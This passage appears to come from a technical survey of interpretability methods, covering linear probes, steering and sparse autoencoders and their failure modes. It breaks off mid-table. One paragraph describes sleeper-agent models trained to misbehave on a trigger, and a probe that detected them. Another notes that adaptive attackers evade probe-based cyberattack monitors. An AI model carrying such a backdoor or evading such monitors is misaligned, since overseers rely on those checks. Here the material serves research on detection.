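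Interference between features is usually much smaller than in the worst case. If the feature directions are random, each of k interfering features contributes about 1/√m, where m is the width. These contributions add up to k/√m if they all have the same sign, but the signs are usually mixed and the total is closer to √(k/m), which is 0.16 for k = 100 and m = 4,096. A linear readout can therefore work on most inputs at a width far below that needed to guarantee success on all of them.

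For yes-or-no features, Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for decoders with a bias and a ReLU. If the ReLU's output is positive exactly when the feature is active, then a threshold on the linear reading already separates the two cases. The same distinction reconciles this bound with the antipodal example, where the ReLU decoder fails whenever both features are active. These failures barely affect the average error when p is small, but they rule out a guarantee that covers every input with two active features.

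Linear readouts can also be accurate when the feature directions aren't orthogonal to one another, provided each readout direction vᵢ is nearly orthogonal to the feature directions wⱼ of all the other features. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case by adding one long vector to every feature direction and another, nearly at right angles to it, to every readout direction. All the feature directions then point almost the same way, and so do all the readout directions, but the readings stay accurate. This construction is impossible if all the vectors must have length close to 1, and each readout direction must then be close to its own feature direction.

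### Training a linear probe

Nobody knows W for a trained language model, so researchers often start with a single property that they can label. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image networks, Inception v3 and ResNet-50. A *linear probe* for whether a text is in French could be made as follows:

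1. Collect texts with labels, such as 1,000 in French and 1,000 in other languages, and choose a layer and a token position.
2. Run the network on each text and save the activation vector h, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
3. Fit a direction v and a constant b so that v·h + b predicts the label. The usual method is logistic regression, which turns v·h + b into a probability and adjusts v and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible.
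4. Use a separate validation set to choose settings such as the layer and the decision threshold.
5. Measure accuracy on test texts that played no part in the earlier steps.

The last step is essential because activation vectors are so long. With 2,000 training texts and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit every training label, even if the labels are random. A common test score is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher reading than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

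### Trained probes and differences of means

A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), using terms from Haufe and colleagues, calls this difference of means a *pattern*, the direction in which activations move when the property changes. It calls a trained probe a *filter*, the direction from which the property is easiest to read.

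In the first section's example, the French direction was (1, 0) and the dog direction was (0.6, 0.8). If dogs are equally common in French and other texts, the difference of means points along (1, 0), the true feature direction. A good probe has to ignore dogs, so it reads along something close to (1, −0.75), at right angles to the dog direction. This is a poor vector to add to an activation, however, because it equals 1.56 times the French direction minus 0.94 times the dog direction. Adding it would make the text more French and also remove dogs. (The difference of means has its own weakness. If the French texts mention dogs more often than the others, it picks up part of the dog direction.)

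In general, let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the two classes and Σ the covariance within them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the directions

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference of means. A small one, when Σ has an inverse, gives approximately the *Fisher discriminant*, the best linear classifier if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. They tested these directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, both as probes and for *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. To keep the comparison fair, they chose steering strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering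 favoured directions closer to the difference of means than probing did.

The difference of means doesn't always steer better than trained probes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows. The difference of means separated the cases best, but it scored 0.156 when used for steering, compared with 0.530 for the average of four trained probes.

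Sometimes the choice hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine of at least 0.98 between the two kinds of direction for compassion in both models tested. It was only 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more.

### Controls for the probe's own contribution

A flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself instead of reading out something the network represents. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a *control task*, which Barez and colleagues recommend reporting with every probe. The task assigns each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with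 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the representation.

Another approach, from Voita and Titov, uses *minimum description length*, which accounts for both how well a probe predicts the labels and how complex the probe is. A property that a simple probe can extract then counts as more strongly encoded than one that needs a complex probe. Even a simple probe's results need to be compared with results from an untrained network, because a linear probe can read many functions of the input from a random network's activations.

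An ordinary probe can also combine small clues from thousands of neurons, so its success doesn't show where the information is. *Sparse probing* limits the probe to a few neurons and measures how its accuracy changes as that number falls. In a 2023 study that Shi and colleagues describe, Gurnee and colleagues used this method to probe the Pythia family of language models for more than a hundred yes-or-no properties. In the middle layers, they found single neurons that detect French text or program code. Removing one French neuron's contribution (ablating it) raised the loss on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Even a neuron that detects French well may therefore contribute little to a large model's predictions.

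In early layers, neurons that responded to a particular compound word also responded to many unrelated word sequences. For one compound, summing the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the data. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence of superposition, since the compound can be identified from the group but not from any single neuron. They did not try to show that the layer has more recoverable features than neurons. Each neuron might instead detect some finer property that the compound shares with the other sequences.

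### When a probe meets new data

A probe may rely on something that merely accompanies the property in its training data, and a test set from the same source can't reveal this. Early truth probes failed on negated sentences, which suggested that they had learned features correlated with truth in their training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes a similar failure in probes for language proficiency. Their performance dropped by 37.9% on texts from a different source, apparently because they relied on the texts' language and topic.

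Some probes do generalise. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes on grammatical phenomena and datasets they had not been trained on. Excluding tests on the phenomenon used for training reduced the proportion of successful probes by only 2% to 4% on average. Accuracy was still 7% to 14% higher on that phenomenon than on others, so the probes probably combined a general signal with more specific ones.

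Probes can also do poorly on inputs longer than those they were trained on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found this with probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One reason is that some probes average their readings over all tokens, so a long harmless passage can outweigh a short harmful one. If 20 tokens about an attack read +5 and 10,000 harmless tokens read −1, the average is −0.99 and the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest reading instead of the average helped with long prompts, but the probes also needed varied training data to cope with other changes in the input. Even the improved probes didn't substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the detector.

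Superposition can also make linear probes fail for a geometric reason. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that a linear probe can be perfect on its training data and fail on new combinations of features, because a boundary that is flat in terms of feature values may not be flat in the activation space. For example, suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0) and values between 0.5 and 1, and two other features lie 45 degrees to either side, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Only one of the three is active at a time. The point halfway between the two neighbours is (0.71, 0), which the target feature can also produce. Any straight boundary that puts both neighbours on its "absent" side also puts this point there, so no linear probe can classify every case correctly. The problem would not appear in training data that lacked the neighbours.

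A sparse decoder can recover the features in this example if it is given the three directions, because each feature produces points on a different ray. In experiments with artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave a sparse solver the true feature directions, and it recovered new combinations almost perfectly. In a language model, researchers have to estimate the directions first.

### Testing whether the network uses the feature

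A property can be readable from a layer even if nothing later in the network depends on it. *Amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests for such dependence by removing what the probe found:

h̃ = h − ((h·v)/‖v‖²)·v

The modified activation h̃ has no component along the probe direction v. A related procedure, *iterative nullspace projection*, trains a new probe on the modified activations, removes its direction too, and repeats these steps to remove the linearly readable information. If the network then performs worse on a task, the removed information probably helped it do that task. If performance doesn't change, the network may not use the information, or may store another copy elsewhere.

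Removing one feature can also change others. In the French and dog example, an activation of (2.6, 0.8) has a French value of 2 and a dog value of 1. Projecting out (1, −0.75) leaves (1.32, 1.76), which has a French value of 0 but a dog value of 2.2. If the network then behaves differently, the higher dog value could be the cause. Subtracting 2 times the French direction instead would leave the dog value at 1.

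*Activation patching* replaces a component of an activation instead of deleting it. To test a French probe, researchers run the network on a French text, save the activation's component along v, and insert it while the network processes an English text. If the output becomes more French, the inserted component contains information the network uses. The test can miss a real effect if it targets the wrong layer or token position.

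Probe directions often fail these tests. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained a probe to recognise examples in which a model carries an error through its written reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction changed the error rate no more than steering along random directions. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions linked to a model abandoning its answer under pressure. In two models, removing directions with validation scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect. In a third, removing a direction with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of abandoned answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but the score of 0.632 was statistically significant, so significance alone does not show that a direction affects the model's behaviour.

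Interventions need controls as well, because any large enough change to an activation can affect the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction changed the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one steering strength. The probe's direction moved the outcome 23.7 points up or 17.8 points down relative to the random direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used stricter controls. It compared difference-of-means steering vectors with vectors of the same length, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupted unrelated text to the same degree. The real vectors produced an average gain of 0.124 on the paper's measure of behaviour, while all the controls stayed near zero. That rules out general disruption as the explanation, but other directions might produce the same behaviour just as well.

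### Six claims about a feature

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that people make about features, which need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The activations contain some information about the feature | A decoder predicts it better than a guess that ignores the activations |
| Accessible | A given class of decoder recovers its value to a stated accuracy | A sufficiently high score for that class on held-out inputs |
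| Direction identified | The estimated direction is the feature's own direction wᵢ | A recovery guarantee whose assumptions hold, or a test with known directions |
| Replaceable | A reconstruction can stand in for the activation | The network behaves the same after the substitution |
| Causally used | The feature affects behaviour through the claimed pathway | Changing the feature has the expected effect, with controls |
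| Mechanism explained | The account describes how the network computes its output | It correctly predicts the effects of interventions that it was not fitted to |

The claims are ordered roughly from least to most ambitious, but they don't form a strict chain of implication. A probe can recover a feature's value without identifying its direction, as the French example shows. A reconstruction can preserve a network's behaviour while computing it differently.

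A high probe score supports only the first two claims, but those are enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on *sleeper agents*, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe was a difference of means taken from simple questions and answers about doing something dangerous, which included neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour. It detected triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a monitor only has to separate triggered from untriggered prompts, so it doesn't need to identify the mechanism behind the misbehaviour.

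A low score means only that this probe, trained on these labels and data, failed to find the property at this location. The linear probes for black and white discs in Othello did poorly because the network stored discs as "mine" and "yours" instead. A score may also be low because the decoder is too weak. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. For one reasoning model, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64, while a probe with a nonlinear hidden layer reached 0.76 on the same activations.

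A successful intervention with good controls is evidence that a direction affects the network's behaviour. It doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction in the same way, because the added vector may change several features at once or act through a pathway that ordinary inputs don't use.

In a study that Shi and colleagues describe, Makelov and colleagues went further by combining several tests. They used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the relevant attributes, such as which names appear and in what order. For each value of an attribute, Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations for sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. They then approximated each activation as the overall average plus the vectors for that sentence's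 attribute values.

Replacing the activations with these approximations preserved the model's performance on the task, and removing the approximated part destroyed it as thoroughly as replacing the whole activation with its average. Editing a single attribute had nearly the same effect as swapping in an activation from a sentence with that attribute changed. This is good evidence that the attributes are replaceable and causally used in this task. But the method needs a complete list of attributes, and it misses any property that changes the spread of the activations without changing their average.

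## Sparse dictionaries: how unknown feature directions are estimated

Training a probe requires labelled examples, so probes can only detect properties that someone has already named. To find other features, researchers estimate the feature directions and values together from the activations alone. They use sparse coding, as Arora and colleagues did for word vectors, to find a shared list of directions, or *dictionary*, so that each activation is approximately a weighted sum of only a few of them. Principal component analysis is unsuitable because it returns at most m directions, all at right angles, while a layer in superposition may have more than m that overlap.

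The neuroscientists Olshausen and Field applied this idea to photographs of natural scenes in 1996. They looked for a set of image elements in which a few, added together, could reproduce any small patch. The elements they found resembled the short, oriented edges that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to. Barez and colleagues trace current methods back to this work. Classic algorithms alternate between improving the dictionary and solving for sparse values with the dictionary held fixed. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this process is too slow for the millions or billions of tokens that work on language models requires.

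A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, replaces the slow solver with a single neural-network layer. In 2023, Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. applied SAEs to language models and found many directions that people could interpret.

### The algorithm

Researchers choose the number of latents, n, in advance, usually several times m or more. The SAE turns an activation h into n latent values z, and turns those into a reconstruction ĥ:

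z = ReLU(E(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of D is a candidate feature direction of length 1. E is the encoder, and b and c are learned constants. (SAE papers call D the decoder. In the sense used so far, E and the ReLU are the decoder, because they estimate feature values.) Training adjusts all of these to minimize the average over many activations of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty. The researcher sets the penalty's strength, λ. The columns of D must have a fixed length because training could otherwise halve every latent value and double every column, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

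As an example of one pass through the SAE, suppose training has found the toy model's five pentagon directions, so that they are the columns of D and the rows of E, with c zero and every entry of b equal to −0.309. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then h = (1, 0). The encoder computes the same values as the toy model's decoder with this bias, so z = (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0). The SAE has identified the right feature but underestimated its value. The reconstruction is 0.691 times the first column of D, or (0.691, 0), and the squared error is 0.095. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.069 and the total loss is about 0.165.

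Training favors these directions if features are rarely active together. The activations then lie mostly on five rays, and a column along each ray reconstructs an activation on that ray with one latent. Columns pointing elsewhere leave an error or need a second latent, which raises the penalty.

When features occur together, an SAE can identify the wrong ones even with the correct dictionary. If the first and third features both equal 1, their directions add up to exactly 0.618 times the second direction. The SAE then detects only the second feature, with value 0.309. A better encoder wouldn't help, because the second feature alone, with value 0.618, would produce the same activation.

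### What the variants repair

The penalty makes latent values too small, an effect called *shrinkage*. Suppose one latent is active, its direction is correct and its true value is f. Training minimizes (f − z)² + λz, and the best z is f − λ/2. The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses one set of readings to decide which latents are active and another to estimate their values, and applies the penalty only to the first. According to Shi and colleagues, it often needs about half as many active latents for the same accuracy, mostly because it learns better directions and partly because it removes shrinkage. In a blinded comparison, people found its latents about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs.

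Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, got similar results with less computation. They raised each zᵢ in the penalty to the power p and lowered p from 1 to 0.2 during training. Lowering p brings the penalty closer to a count of active latents.

TopK, from Gao and colleagues (2024), drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest readings for each token. In the pentagon with k = 1 and no biases, this leaves the first latent with a value of exactly 1. Some latents stop activating and therefore stop learning. These *dead latents* made up as much as 90% of very large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary with 16 million latents by starting the encoder as the transpose of D and training dead latents to reproduce what the live ones missed.

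TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however much there is to represent. BatchTopK keeps the largest readings across a whole batch of tokens, so only the average number per token is fixed. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets readings below it to zero, and leaves readings above it unchanged. In the pentagon, JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 reads a feature with value 0.5 as exactly 0.5, whereas the ReLU with its bias gives 0.19. JumpReLU's penalty counts active latents directly. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves that count unchanged, so training has to use an approximate gradient.

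Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, called absorption. Because training favors activating fewer latents, an SAE may represent a golden retriever with only its "golden retriever" latent, leaving its "dog" latent inactive. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains the first few to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. The early latents therefore have to cover general concepts without relying on specialized ones. Shi and colleagues report that this greatly reduced absorption in a test on Gemma-2-2B, but explained two percentage points less of the variance.

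### Training on the network's output

All these versions try to reproduce the activation, and squared error gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, even though the network may hardly use them. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead replaced the activation with its reconstruction, ran the remaining layers and trained the SAE to keep the output probabilities close to the originals. They measured the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

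They compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

| What the SAE learns to reproduce | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The second SAE's reconstructions led to quite different activations in later layers, so the network may have reached the same output through different computations. Its latents also changed a lot with the random seed. Adding the later layers' activations to the training target largely fixed both problems. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

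Braun and colleagues plotted the layer 10 latents of two SAEs, an ordinary one and one trained on both the output and later activations, placing similar directions close together. One region contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and two from the other. All of them pointed away from the direction of greatest variance in the activations, which is almost exactly the direction of the unusually large activations at the first token.

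To test whether this direction matters elsewhere, Braun and colleagues replaced its component at all later tokens with the component from other texts. The output barely changed, with a KL divergence of 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading principal components. The ordinary SAE had still reproduced the component accurately, so training on reconstruction error had used some of its capacity on something that barely affects the output. The 593 latents were not all wasted, however, because they point partly away from that direction and some were interpretable individually.

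### When the true directions can be recovered

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the dictionary is correct. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if enough data would determine it. A dictionary is, at best, identifiable up to the order of its latents and, if latents can be negative, their signs.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs without biases on features arranged in pairs and polygons, like those in the toy models. In their analysis, the true directions minimize the reconstruction loss, but the SAE can still return the wrong feature values. Suppose three features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, where the first has its own dimension and the other two share one as an antipodal pair. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first. If three features form a triangle and have values 0.7, 0.5 and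 0.3, it returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit where p approaches zero, so that two features are almost never active at once, and only if no two directions have a positive inner product.

Other guarantees allow several features to be active at once but need different assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one SAE variant recovers the features if each activation contains few features, each feature is strong enough when present, different features rarely occur together, and their directions are well separated.

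Nelson and colleagues ask whether two SAEs trained separately on the same data would agree. They prove that some dictionaries allow two equally accurate encoders that activate different latents on the same inputs, so agreeing on the directions is not enough. The pentagon shows how this can happen, since the first and third directions together can produce the same activation as the second alone. They also prove that two SAEs must nearly agree on both directions and values, given unlimited data, if:

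- both reconstruct almost every activation accurately;
- the directions active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to orthogonal;
- latents occur in enough different combinations, so that no two are always active together;
- the latent values vary enough.

The second condition is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property. It covers only combinations that actually occur, so it can be estimated from data.

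Nelson and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial data with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions and 40 active features. When they paired up the latents of two ordinary TopK SAEs, the average cosine between the paired directions was only 0.61. TopK was at a disadvantage because the artificial features could be negative and its latents can't. Allowing negative values, encouraging near-orthogonality and using a five-step encoder raised the average cosine to 0.999. On the language model Pythia-160M, however, the same changes lowered it from 0.81 to 0.80, even though they gave the best reconstruction. Agreement between SAEs is necessary for recovering the network's own features but doesn't prove it, because two SAEs can agree and both be wrong.

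According to Shi and colleagues, *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that the training objective can also have several solutions and can produce dead latents. These theorems apply to a trained language model only if its features meet the assumptions, and checking that would require knowing the features.

### Tests with known answers

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations that are harder to decompose and more realistic than random sparse sums. Its standard test has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and about two-thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its parent is. The additive model holds exactly, so curved representations can't explain a failure.

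Each SAE had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the authors expect SAEs on language models to have fewer latents than features too. They matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction and scored it by F1 (maximum 1), which combines the fraction of the latent's activations where the feature is present with the fraction of the feature's occurrences where the latent activates. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Linear probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The features were therefore easy to read linearly, and the SAEs' difficulty was finding them without labels.

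The best reconstruction came from SAEs that use *matching pursuit*, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. However, their latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features less well, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations. A more powerful encoder had given almost perfect results on Nelson and colleagues' artificial data, but that SAE had exactly one latent per feature, and the features had no hierarchy.

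Matching the number of latents to the number of features isn't always enough to recover the features either. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and 3,200 latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a learned direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true directions in the same setting, so recovery can depend heavily on the details of the method.

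Board games offer a middle ground between artificial data and language. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on the sixth layer of two small transformers, one trained on records of chess games and the other on Othello. These models receive only the moves, but their activations contain the state of the board, which researchers can calculate exactly. The study used two scores:

- *Coverage* finds the single latent that best detects each property, such as a knight on f3, and averages the F1 scores over all properties.
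- *Board reconstruction* uses 1,000 games to find latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a property, then uses them to predict the pieces on the board in 1,000 other games.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, untrained transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
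| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs clearly captured some of what the transformers had learned. Most of the board could be read from the latents, but often no single latent corresponded to a given piece on a given square. One reason is that a latent may detect a common arrangement of several pieces, which improves reconstruction more than coverage.

The scores need controls because some of the board can be predicted without understanding the game. At the first layer of the chess model, where probes recovered little board information, the board reconstruction score was still 0.52, but it fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares. SAEs with 8,192 latents also scored better on board properties than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good by the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity.

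### Dictionary size and the number of features

By 2024, researchers had trained SAEs with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. Training Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3.

Researchers choose these sizes before training, and even the number of live latents, about 12 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, is not a count of features. A dictionary that is too small may merge several features into one latent, while a larger one may split a feature into several, as with the ten latents that cover a single curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Gemma Scope researchers warn that many of its latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not prove that there are 30 million features. The number of live latents also depends on the training target. Braun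 and colleagues compared three SAEs at layer 6. All started with 46,080 latents and preserved the model's performance about equally well, but they ended up with quite different numbers of live latents.

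## Where sparse dictionaries misreport a network's features

The tests on artificial data showed that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well from a few latents and still divide those activations into the wrong parts. Several faults can cause this.

### Splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower latents often replace a single broad one. Shi and colleagues cite an apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues saw split into versions for different contexts. Such *splitting* could mean that the larger dictionary has found finer features, but splitting can also lower the training loss when the network has no finer features.

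Makelov and colleagues generated points in 100 dimensions from two round clusters, so the data had exactly two features. For every penalty strength up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary with two. The extra latents presumably help by fitting some of the scatter within each cluster. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found that a yes-or-no attribute, the position of a name in the sentence, was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no evident theme, and the sets hardly overlapped.

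### Absorption

In *absorption*, as with the golden retriever earlier, a general latent goes silent where a more specific one is active. This can happen even when feature directions don't overlap at all. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have orthogonal directions w₁ and w₂ of length 1. Every golden retriever is a dog, so the activation is w₁ + w₂ for golden retrievers and w₁ for other dogs. Two dictionaries reconstruct both cases exactly:

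| | Columns | Latent values, other dogs | Latent values, golden retrievers | Penalty, golden retrievers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | w₁ and w₂ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorbing | w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The absorbing dictionary has the lower penalty, so training prefers it. It also needs only one active latent for a golden retriever, which makes it attractive to a TopK SAE. Its "dog" latent reads along w₁ − w₂, and that reading is zero for golden retrievers. Chanin and colleagues (2025), who derived this mechanism, showed that the penalty falls steadily as the dictionary changes from correct to absorbing, so nothing stops gradient descent from going there. (Their proof covers one path between the two dictionaries. It doesn't show that absorption is the best solution overall.)

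Absorption is easy to miss because every text that activates the "dog" latent does contain a dog. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detected words beginning with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero cut the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the "begins with S" direction from the "short" latent, so this latent was evidently representing the first letter in place of the general one.

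Across many dictionaries, absorption affected up to about 35% of cases on average, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. That figure depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand, and it covers only features for first letters.

### Hedging

A dictionary with too few latents makes a different error: it mixes correlated features, which Chanin and colleagues call *hedging*. Suppose w₁ represents dogs, w₂ represents golden retrievers, half of all dogs are golden retrievers, and the dictionary has only one latent. If that latent points along w₁, it misses w₂ on every golden retriever, and the average squared error is 0.5. The best direction, 0.85w₁ + 0.53w₂, lowers the error to 0.19, but the SAE then reconstructs a poodle as 0.72w₁ + 0.45w₂, as though it were partly a golden retriever. The reconstruction term causes this, so removing the sparsity penalty would not help.

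Choosing a width is therefore hard. Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench, a set of tests, on more than 200 dictionaries. They found that going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every type of SAE but worsened absorption for every type except Matryoshka. The number of active latents matters too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too few produce mixtures of correlated features, while too many produce other kinds of mixtures. They think many published SAEs use too few.

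A mixed latent can accurately reflect the network, because networks can merge correlated features themselves. Distinguishing this from a dictionary error requires evidence about the network as well as the dictionary.

### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs found the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP in Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder pairings agreed and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents,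 the figure was 30%.

Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues (2025) found much better agreement, with matches for 94% of latents between two dictionaries of 3,072. The results are compatible, since Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow and is higher for SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Leask and colleagues also found that latents depend on dictionary size. They trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, and it explained 55% of the directions' variance using about four latents for each. Many latents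 may therefore be compounds of simpler ones, although the researchers tested only the dictionary's weights, not how the network uses the directions.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see which latents reappeared across runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

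As a group, the unstable latents occupied a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, and the main directions of that part in one run described another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run finds the same region but divides it up differently. They reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. Twenty directions in one plane overlap heavily, and a few active latents can fit the same data in many ways.

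This mechanism is plausible, but "subspace" suggests a smaller region than the one measured in GPT-2, where the unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions. Agreement on a region that large does not show what any individual latent in it means.

More training helps only up to a point, and in the GPT-2 experiment the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's after 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the latents have settled.

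### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests can tell a trained dictionary from a largely random one. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B alongside three handicapped versions:

- *Frozen decoder*: the dictionary directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains normally.
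- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's reading directions are random and never change, while the thresholds and the dictionary train.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training, although most of its directions had barely moved.

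The tests covered reconstruction, probing and editing. For probing, a classifier had to detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from the one or five most relevant latents. For editing, the researchers transferred latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still getting its other attributes right. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

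| | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
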